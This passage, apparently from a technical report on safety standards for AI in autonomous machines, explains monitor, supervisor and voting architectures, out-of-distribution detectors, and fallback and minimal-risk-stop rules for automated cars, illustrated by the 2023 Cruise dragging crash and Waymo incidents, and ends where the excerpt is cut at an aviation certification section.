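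IEEE indexes the published standard under terms such as "anomalous behavior", "hazardous situations", "regulatory context", "responsible stakeholder" and "residual risk". The standard also refers to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide to writing about safety in standards, according to a catalogue record from IEEE (2024). These terms suggest a familiar safety-engineering routine in which the developer identifies abnormal behaviours that could cause harm where the system will operate, designs a fallback for each, and has a responsible person judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor who checks these process and design requirements learns little about how often the fallbacks succeed.

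### The evidence base and the 7009.1 project

The working group also published *7009X EB*, a list of the literature it had consulted, which few standards committees do. The version that Wallace describes has 505 entries. Of these, 365 (72 per cent) are systematic reviews, 70 are individual empirical studies, 44 are standards and other reference works, 20 are summaries, and six contain operational information. *7009X EB* includes parts 6 and 7 of IEC 61508.

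The total overstates how many sources the group had listed when IEEE members voted on the standard. The group first formally compiled the list in December 2022, more than five years into the project, with 263 sources. The list had grown to 322 by June 2023, in the last version before balloting began that November. Many later entries belong to a follow-up project, although some are older sources that the group already had but had left out. Each entry gives a title, a year and a link but not the requirement it supports, so a developer can't use the list to look up why IEEE chose a particular requirement. Wallace also warns that inclusion does not mean a source influenced the text.

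IEEE authorised the follow-up project, P7009.1, on 12 November 2024 and has not yet completed it. The *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* will define capabilities for intervening when a system behaves abnormally in operation, as part of the operator's safety management system. IEEE 7009 covers design, so the new project extends the work to the period after delivery. The search terms for the project's literature also reflect this focus, and include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident". The project's scope does not include a scale from weak to strong.

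### A monitor that switches to a fallback

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes three architectures for failing safely, which engineers can use separately or together. The easiest to picture has a monitor and a non-AI fallback, which may be a second controller or just a switch that cuts the power. The monitor watches the AI while the machine runs and hands control to the fallback when it detects a problem.

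The fallback for a warehouse truck whose network chooses the speed and route could be a few lines of code that apply the brakes. A drone needs a more elaborate fallback. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. Stopping is an even harder choice for a car, because a stationary car can be a hazard.

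The monitor can watch the network's inputs, its outputs or its internal state. An input monitor flags pictures unlike the training data, since nobody has tested the network on those. Simple limits, such as a minimum brightness, are unlikely to find the gaps in data with thousands of dimensions. An output monitor compares the command with a known boundary or with a second model, so it can also catch a bad answer to an ordinary picture. A monitor of the internal state uses signs of uncertainty, such as how far the chosen answer outscores the others. ISO/IEC warn that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence, and this kind of monitor would miss those.

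The arrangement assumes that the machine can still reach the safe state when the monitor raises the alarm. A truck that travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs one metre to stop, or two metres if the monitor takes half a second to decide. The arrangement also assumes that whatever misleads the network does not mislead the monitor. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens can mislead both. ISO/IEC allow engineers to build the monitor with AI, but then want them to justify how independent it is. Farrell and colleagues describe a stricter design for a nuclear inspection robot, in which the safety system is physically separate from the control system.

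Monitors can work well when engineers know what to look for. In another project in the same report, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, covering matters such as the point of contact and the force. When they injected faults, the monitors detected them. The trials also exposed a weakness in the testing, because requirements that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

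### A supervisor that keeps the AI within limits

A supervisor checks every command from the network, even when the network has not failed. It adjusts any command that would take the machine outside a safe envelope, a set of actions or states that engineers have worked out in advance. The simplest version is a fixed limit on the output, such as a top speed of 0.5 m/s. ISO/IEC point out that such simple limits can restrict a network so much that it behaves like the limiter, and the owner gets no benefit for the cost of the network.

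A fixed limit also ignores momentum. A speed that is safe ten metres from a shelf is dangerous half a metre from it, and the truck cannot change speed instantly. For such machines ISO/IEC suggest barrier functions, which come from control theory. Engineers choose a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The supervisor lets a command through only if

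d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant. The closer *h* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it is at least *h*₀ · e^(−*γt*) after *t* seconds, so it can approach zero but never drop below it. There must also be a permitted command that satisfies the condition in every safe state, or the supervisor will have nothing to let through.

For the truck, let *d* be the distance to a stationary obstacle, *v* the speed and *b* the strongest braking available. A suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If *u* is the acceleration the network outputs, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*b*, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1). The table gives the limit for a truck moving at 2 m/s, with *b* = 2 m/s² and *γ* = 1 per second.

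| Distance to obstacle | Distance left after an emergency stop (*h*) | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² (brake) |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (brake fully) |

The truck can always brake fully, so a permitted command always exists. The network can issue any command in open space, but the range of permitted commands gradually narrows as the truck nears the obstacle.

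This mathematical guarantee depends on the figures that engineers put into it. If the floor is wet and the brakes manage only 1 m/s², a truck that starts to brake one metre from a shelf hits it at about 1.4 m/s. If a person steps out half a metre ahead, *h* becomes negative at once and no command can help. If *d* comes from the network's own estimate of distance, an overestimate can make the supervisor intervene too late.

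Barrier functions also do little to bring a machine back from the edge of the envelope, and the envelopes they produce are usually conservative. ISO/IEC therefore describe using them as detectors, with a conventional controller taking over to stabilise the machine when *h* gets too small. The supervisor is then a monitor with a fallback, though its alarm has a precise meaning.

### Several models that vote

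The remaining architecture replaces one network with several and combines their answers, usually by majority. Suppose three networks look for people, each is wrong on 1 per cent of pictures, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Voting has cut the error rate by a factor of about 33 without making any of the networks better.

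The result depends on the networks making independent mistakes, which is hard to achieve. If all three share a tenth of their mistakes, perhaps because each of them classifies a person under an umbrella as a parasol, the majority is wrong on about 0.12 per cent of pictures. The improvement shrinks to a factor of eight, and most of the remaining errors are shared, so adding more networks of the same kind will not remove them.

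ISO/IEC therefore want engineers to combine redundancy with diversity. Separate teams can train the networks on different data, labelled by different rules, and run them on different hardware with different sensors. ISO/IEC do not specify how to measure whether the networks are different enough. For a safety argument, they suggest using verification and simulation to show that the networks have no common cause of failure, but a simulation contains only the situations somebody thought to include.

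Some kinds of redundancy do not address learned mistakes. A computer can repeat a calculation three times and take the majority result, which catches a brief hardware fault, but a network that mistakes a person for a shadow will normally do so all three times. Combining the outputs of different networks can also create a new error. If one network steers left around a pillar and another steers right, averaging their outputs steers straight into the pillar.

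### What an independent monitor is worth

A short calculation shows how much a monitor can contribute and how easily the benefit disappears. Suppose the truck's controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor misses 1 per cent of such errors. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the error, the rate of unsafe events is

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

That is one in 100,000 hours, the upper limit of SIL 1 for a function that works all the time. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as glare on a shared camera. The monitor still misses 1 per cent of the rest, so the rate is

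10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The system is now six times as dangerous and no longer meets SIL 1. Improving the monitor's handling of ordinary errors hardly helps, because even if it caught every one, the shared errors would still cause 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The engineers would do better to give the monitor its own sensor.

A usable monitor must also raise few false alarms. If it makes ten decisions a second and wrongly raises the alarm once in 10,000 decisions, it stops the truck needlessly 3.6 times an hour, and a warehouse would probably switch it off. To allow only one needless stop in a 40-hour week, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 1.4 million decisions. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the truck stops, but this takes another 0.2 seconds, in which the truck travels 40 cm. It also prevents fewer needless stops than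 it would if the monitor's errors were independent, because pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and a monitor that misjudges one will often misjudge the next.

Engineers also have to show that the monitor misses no more than 1 per cent of errors. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, they need about 300 errors in a row without a miss. The controller makes one error in 1,000 hours, so 300 natural errors would take 300,000 hours, as long as testing the whole truck to 10⁻⁵ directly. The monitor saves test time only if engineers inject errors artificially, and the result then depends on how closely those errors resemble natural ones.

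### How well detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors for neural networks are out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much each input differs from the training data. Some look ahead, such as a design for an autonomous ship in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) that predicts the vessel's next state and checks whether it would be unfamiliar. Measurements from 2026 suggest that out-of-distribution detectors are still far from matching the monitor in the calculation.

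Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen abnormal input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. But a machine in use needs one fixed threshold, above which it stops. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, therefore also reports the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of abnormal cases. At that threshold, a detector that guesses would also raise the alarm on about 95 per cent of normal cases. For eight of the nine kinds of anomaly, the same detector ranked best on both measures. For the ninth, which altered how the simulated machine responded to its own actions, the best detector differed between the two. A standard that specified only a minimum AUROC could therefore lead a developer to choose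 a detector with more false alarms than necessary.

The threshold matters most when false alarms have to be rare. *RAPT* (2026) tests detectors on simulated humanoid robots and allows false alarms in only 0.5 per cent of normal episodes. Several older detectors distinguished normal from abnormal episodes reasonably well overall but missed many abnormal ones under this limit, because the most unusual normal movements scored much like the mildest abnormal ones. The new detector's detection rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of the best older one, a large gain, though the limit still allows one false alarm in every 200 normal episodes.

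Results are weaker for robots that perform varied tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares ways to detect failures of π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The model completed 40.3 per cent of its tasks in the main test. Detectors are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not interrupted. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a detector that missed 36 per cent of failures and interrupted 36 per cent of successes would score 0.64. Five out-of-distribution detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on tasks like those in their training data and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new ones. On a physical robot, one of the five scored about 0.68 on a task with cubes. In a kitchen, it scored 0.78 on familiar tasks and 0.63 on new ones.

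Part of the trouble is that these detectors measure whether an input is unfamiliar, which is different from whether the system will fail. A robot can drop a cup in a familiar kitchen or succeed in a strange one. The detectors may be more useful for slower decisions. If the pictures from a warehouse drift away from the training data over several weeks, a detector can prompt the developers to retrain the network and revise the safety case. A false alarm then takes up an engineer's afternoon but does not stop the truck.

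### Why the old rules fit the monitor

Engineers can specify, trace and test a conventional monitor in the way IEC 61508 expects, which they cannot do with a neural network. The monitor's developers can write down beforehand what it should do, for instance "brake fully if the distance to the nearest obstacle is less than the stopping distance plus 20 cm". A second engineer can trace each part of that rule to a few lines of code, and a tester can run every branch. They can do all this without knowing how the network chose its route.

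The same reasoning doesn't extend to every monitor. Out-of-distribution detectors, which look for unfamiliar pictures, are usually learned models themselves, with no written specification for "unfamiliar". Engineers therefore have to choose between monitors that check simple physical facts such as distance and speed, which fit the old rules best, and monitors that could detect subtler mistakes but raise many of the same questions as the network they monitor.

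Engineers also disagree about how far a system's safety can depend on a simple monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a network that performs a car function at ASIL D, the strictest of the car industry's four integrity levels, with a monitor generated from a formal specification and verified only to ASIL B. The monitor would detect the network's silent failures and trigger a verified safe state. The proposal is attractive because the monitor is much easier to verify than the network. However, ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, allows engineers to split a level D requirement between two independent parts only if their levels add up to D, so a part at level B needs a partner at level B or higher. The network would therefore still need an integrity level of its own, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. Verifying the monitor to level D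 would avoid this problem but take more work.

### Cheaper proofs for conventional software

The strongest evidence for a conventional monitor is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026), Yao wrote that verified code was still so expensive that developers rarely used it in production, although language models could speed up the work.

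Five months later the AI company Anthropic, with the verification firm Theorem, had its model Claude write such proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with earlier projects, which took experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs come to 180 million lines, about 1.5 million per library. Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker, a comparatively small program, confirms each step. An assessor has to trust the checker and read the statement that Claude proved, but does not have to trust Claude.

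That statement is narrower than "the software is correct". The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library, and inputs smaller than 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Proving that a truck's monitor won't crash is a useful start, since a crashed monitor cannot brake. But the developer also needs a proof that the monitor commands full braking in time for every combination of distance and speed that requires it. An engineer still has to write that requirement and choose the braking figure in it.

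A monitor is a good candidate for this kind of proof because it is small and its requirement is short. If the cost keeps falling, a committee could reasonably require a machine-checked proof for monitors where it now accepts code reviews and tests. In the truck calculation, such a proof would remove the misses caused by programming mistakes. It would not affect the 5 per cent of errors caused by glare on a shared camera, because the program would be correctly processing a wrong measurement.

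## Automated driving and the duty to reach a safe stop

Braking is nearly always enough to make a warehouse truck safe, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway, on a level crossing or in front of a fire station may create a new danger. Driving on to a better place, however, depends on working sensors. Rules for automated cars therefore require a stop that suits the circumstances, and the car's software has to choose it.

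### The minimal risk condition

J3016, a document from the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. It also defines the minimal risk condition, which Stanford CIS (2022) summarizes as where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At levels 4 and 5, the system has to reach the minimal risk condition without human help. Level 4 systems do this within an operational design domain, the conditions they are designed for, such as certain streets in dry weather. Engineers call the steps between the problem and the stop the fallback.

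J3016 defines terms and sets no requirements, so a car can't pass or fail it. A stop in the current lane can qualify as a "minimal risk condition", and so can a stop reached by a longer manoeuvre off the road or back to the depot. Stanford CIS calls the term ambiguous. "Minimal" implies a comparison with other possible stops, and an assessor would need to know which stops to compare.

BSI's *Minimal risk condition* adds that how a vehicle stops depends on its operational design domain and the reason for stopping. On a motorway, a car with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle whose forward lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) is damaged might stop at once.

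Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned, applied this idea in five increasingly severe "degraded states", which it described in a report filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). In the first state, a car with a harmless fault finishes its shift. In the second it returns to the depot, and in the third it pulls over. In the fourth it slows to a stop while avoiding places such as intersections. In the fifth it has lost its main driving system and stops quickly in its lane. The stop becomes simpler as the car loses capabilities, which is sensible as long as the car diagnoses its own condition correctly.

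### Handover and stop under UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157, from the UN's vehicle rules forum in Geneva, WP.29, has been in force since 2021. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while the person in the driver's seat does something else. The system has to manage every situation while it is active, including failures, and must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, according to the copy of the rules at MarkLines. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, with its hazard lights on and normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

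The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes and the minimal risk manoeuvre, according to *UN R157* (2021), GlobalAutoRegs' index of UN vehicle documents. The higher speed makes the fallback much harder. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 m in ten seconds and another 35 m while braking at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it covers 361 m and then 163 m, so the system has to drive safely for more than half a kilometre after detecting a reason to stop.

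An approval authority checks this partly on a test track. A 2020 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, called for at least one physical test per provision where the provision allows it. The manufacturer would also explain, for each scenario on a further list, how the car behaves or why it will never encounter that scenario. One successful handover is very weak evidence of how often the function works, though it is good evidence that the function exists.

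### The UN rules of 2026

WP.29 adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries check cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

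Regulation 185 enters into force for every party to the underlying treaty that has not notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply the rules, according to a United Nations notice (2026). *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from Foretellix, a company that sells test software for automated cars, gives the date as January 2027. The global text does not take effect automatically. Each country must consider adopting it into national law but can decline in writing with reasons, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA is also updating its own voluntary guidance and will accept comments until at least July 2027.

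The new texts replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". The new term sounds less strict, because it requires reducing the risk, but not to the lowest achievable level. In a paper indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, the British delegation lists five reasons for a vehicle to enter this condition: a collision, a fault, a remote command to stop, leaving the operational design domain, and a person's failure to take over. Three months after the vote, the paper still treats the definition as an open question.

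The rules specify when a car must reach the condition but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Possible stopping places include the current lane, the shoulder, a point beyond the next motorway exit and the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. An assessor can check where a car stopped much more easily than whether it was aiming for a safe location.

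Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that authorities will rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and reports from cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Makers still have to test the fallback "sufficiently". The European Commission's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would have makers justify which scenarios they choose and how many, but it drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for sample size. This leaves room for very small samples. If a fallback stops safely in all of twenty trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at 95 per cent confidence.

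According to another British paper, some requirements also have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Makers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that this duty does not cover a car that reaches that condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved both problems. At about 9.29 p.m. a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the next twelve seconds from the Cruise car's data. Its analysis is attached to the report that Cruise filed.

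| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h without braking. The Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h. |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | It hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 12 km/h. |
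| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts to the pedestrian's resistance. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 m further on, with the pedestrian underneath. |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. To avoid any contact, the car would have had to start braking the moment the pedestrian landed. The second movement is much harder to excuse, because an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without finding out more.

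The car drove on because its software got the location of the impact wrong. The software estimated the location from the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. The lidar sensors used for this had almost no view of the pedestrian, apart from a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. A front impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, a map error about the lane's edge made its position appear unacceptable, so it kept moving to reach a better one.

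Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The degraded states did not help at first because the car had not detected anything wrong with itself. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not track them. The wheel sensors eventually triggered the stop. They did not depend on the lidar, and engineers want that kind of independence in a monitor, but their alarm came four seconds after the pullover began.

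California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, stating that Cruise had not disclosed the pullover or the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and GM, found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by that morning but relied on a video to show it, and that a poor internet connection probably spoiled the video in several meetings. It found no proof of deliberate deception. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions, although GM was also a client. The episode is discouraging for rules that depend on makers' reports, because more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings and nobody volunteered it in the briefing to the DMV.

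Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in similar cases, according to Krisher (2023). The change made the fallback simpler and less dependent on decisions made by the software.

Exponent could find the cause because Cruise's software had separate steps for tracking an object, locating an impact and choosing a response. In newer "end-to-end" designs, a single AI model handles the whole task from perception to decision, so an investigator of the same crash might have found no "side impact" entry. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group to consider requirements for such systems, saying it was difficult to see how they decide, reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident.

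### Waymo's stopped cars and the freeway ban

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than employees could answer them.

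Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 employees each answer one request a minute and 30 requests arrive every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each car is behaving cautiously, and the stops would do little harm if they happened on different days. A track test of one car would not reveal the problem, because it depends on the size of the fleet and the number of employees.

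It is also unclear whether a car waiting for an answer has begun a fallback, since it may still be set to continue its trip. Another British paper from October 2026, indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive. In San Francisco, a useful requirement would have been a time limit after which the car must clear the intersection or pull over by itself.

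In November 2026 the problem was that Waymo's driverless cars kept going. California's DMV barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into construction zones and one had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no remedy yet, Carscoops reported.

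A duty to stop when conditions become unsuitable is of little use if the car does not detect the change. A closed lane full of workers may be outside the operational design domain, but the fallback will not start if the software classifies the lane as open.

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Injury crashes are fairly common, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap over that distance. But the result depends on Waymo's choice of comparable drivers, and an average over all roads can hide a problem on a few of them. The data are also much less informative about deaths. Human driving in the United States leads to a little over one death per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected over Waymo's distance even if its cars were no safer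 than human drivers.

The comparison also omits the events that led California to act. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents, and a car that blocks a street in a power cut does not count as an injury crash. A regulator using only this measure would have had no reason to intervene in either case.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of the learned parts

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, gives guidance on AI in cars. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard exists. It builds on two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers equipment that malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The Cruise car's tracking fits the second description well.

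Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers start from a safety requirement for the vehicle and work out what the learned component must do to meet it. They define the inputs the component must handle, limit the errors it may make, and choose measures and thresholds. They then derive requirements for the training and test data, check the data against them, test the component, and analyse its remaining errors. After release, they collect data from the road and retrain and reapprove the model where necessary.

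For the Cruise crash, this could lead to a requirement such as "In the last half-second before contact, the estimated position of a person within 3 m shall be correct to 30 cm in 99.9 per cent of test cases, including people who are lying down or mostly hidden from the lidar." The figures are invented, but such a requirement is testable, and it would have obliged someone to collect data on people lying in front of a bumper, which few ordinary driving records contain.

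ISO does not supply such figures for developers to copy. It considers detailed requirements for the process or the product impossible because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. It asks developers for an assurance argument specific to each project, which they have to re-evaluate periodically. It leaves hazard analysis, which is done at the level of the whole vehicle, to other standards. Applying ISO/PAS 8800 perfectly to the tracking might have prevented the dragging, but the document may not cover the map error or the decision to pull over after a side impact.

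The Netherlands has proposed going further towards process requirements. In October 2026 it presented a UN group with a plan for an "AI management system" that would cover data, development, testing and monitoring. The plan would avoid both AI tests for particular products and new approvals for model updates. This would spare makers much work, but it would leave an authority with less evidence about whether a recently updated system can still recognise a person on the ground.

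### UL 4600 and the argument for safety

UL, an American standards and testing organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. It requires a safety case, with claims and evidence, for the whole product, including its maps, maintenance and remote staff. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. It includes long lists of topics to help developers consider hazards they might have overlooked, and an independent assessor checks the argument for flaws.

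The table gives an invented fragment of such a case, for the claim that a car will not drag a person after a collision.

| Supporting claim | Evidence an assessor could ask for | The Cruise car in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices that it has hit someone. | Impacts with dummies at various speeds and angles | It detected a collision. |
| It locates the impact correctly. | The same tests with dummies lying down and hidden from the lidar | It took a front impact for a side impact. |
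| It recognises when it is already in an acceptable place. | Comparison of the map with the street | The map had the wrong lane edge. |
| It does not move while someone is underneath. | Attempts to pull over with a dummy trapped under the car | It moved about 6 m. |

This method covers the interaction between tracking, map and decision, which a test of the learned component alone would miss. It also makes assumptions visible, because a developer who has to write "the car does not move while someone is underneath" may notice that nothing in the design ensures it.

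Its main weakness is that the developer chooses the claims, so an assessor may not notice that one is missing, such as a claim about people under the car. Two makers can also conform even if their vehicles pose very different levels of risk. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, every maker faces the same basic provisions and an authority can repeat the trials. However, a trial designed around handovers on motorways is unlikely to have included a pedestrian thrown from another vehicle. The sensible course is to require both the argument and a short list of compulsory tests, and to add a test whenever an accident exposes a gap.

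UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements from the road that show developers when a claim is turning out to be false. The European Commission presented UN experts with a trial of two possible indicators on data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and the time left before a collision did so with an AUROC of 0.83. Both are useful as general signs of risky driving, but neither measures whether a car stops in a sensible place. To measure that, a developer could count how often a car moves again within ten seconds of a collision.

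### Choosing a stop when perception is in doubt

Whether a car should pull over after a collision depends on how likely it is that someone is underneath. Let *p* be that probability, *D* the harm done by moving if someone is there, and *S* the expected harm of staying put, for instance because another vehicle runs into the back of the car. Moving is the better choice only if

*pD* < *S*, so *p* < *S*/*D*.

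On a slow city street, dragging someone may be 10,000 times as harmful as staying put, so the car should move only if *p*, the probability of dragging someone, is below 0.0001. On a dark motorway, where a stationary car is in serious danger, dragging someone might be only 50 times as harmful as staying put, so moving is better whenever *p* is below 0.02. These ratios are invented, but they show why no single stopping place suits both roads.

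The car has to estimate *p* with the same sensors and software that have just failed to prevent a collision. They may be damaged, blocked or wrong, and a low estimate is least reliable when a person is too close for the sensors to detect. The Cruise car in effect treated *p* as negligible because it had misjudged where the pedestrian was. Better tracking would make such errors rarer, but showing that they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 collisions would take about 30,000 staged collisions without an error.

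A committee can avoid much of this by specifying the car's response in advance. It could require a car on a city street to stay still after any contact that might involve a person, until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. An assessor can test that rule with a dummy, and the car does not have to locate the person exactly. Cruise's recall brought its cars closer to this behaviour.

Such a rule leads to more stationary cars and more calls to remote staff, which is what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut. The committee writing it therefore also has to specify how quickly someone must answer, how many simultaneous calls the operator must be able to handle, and what the car does if nobody answers. Motorways would need a different rule, so the car would first have to recognise which kind of road it was on. It can usually do this from a map and satellite positioning, without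 its cameras, although maps contain errors too, as the Cruise crash showed.

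## Aviation certification and neural networks for collision avoidance

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's software before the aircraft carries passengers, and they rely heavily on records of how developers wrote and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publish jointly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to meet their rules, and makers of autopilots and engine controls use it routinely. Developers can meet much of the standard for a neural network and still know little about how the network behaves.

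### What DO-178C checks

Engineers first give each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers then write down what the software must do. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement, so that the program contains no functions that weren't asked for.

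Testers derive their tests from the requirements, and a coverage tool records which parts of the code the tests have run. At level C the tests have to run every statement. At level B they also have to produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning sounds when the aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. Level A then requires three tests: low with the wheels up, high with the wheels up, and low with the wheels down. If a programmer has added a branch that switches off the warning at night, the coverage tool will show that no test has reached it.

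The code that runs a neural network is a short loop that computes weighted sums and, in the most common design, replaces negative sums with zero. Each line traces back to a requirement such as "compute the weighted sum". The only decision in the code is whether a sum is negative, and one input normally produces both negative and non-negative sums. A single test can therefore give 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. This is the same coverage problem that TR 5469 describes. If someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, the traces and the coverage figure would stay the same.

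Tests derived from requirements would expose the random network, because its answers would be wrong, but they would be much less likely to expose a trained network that is wrong in a few places. A network with 300 of these units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of zeroed and non-zeroed units. Not all of them can occur, but each one that does is in effect a separate path through the calculation that the coverage tool does not count.

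### Learning assurance

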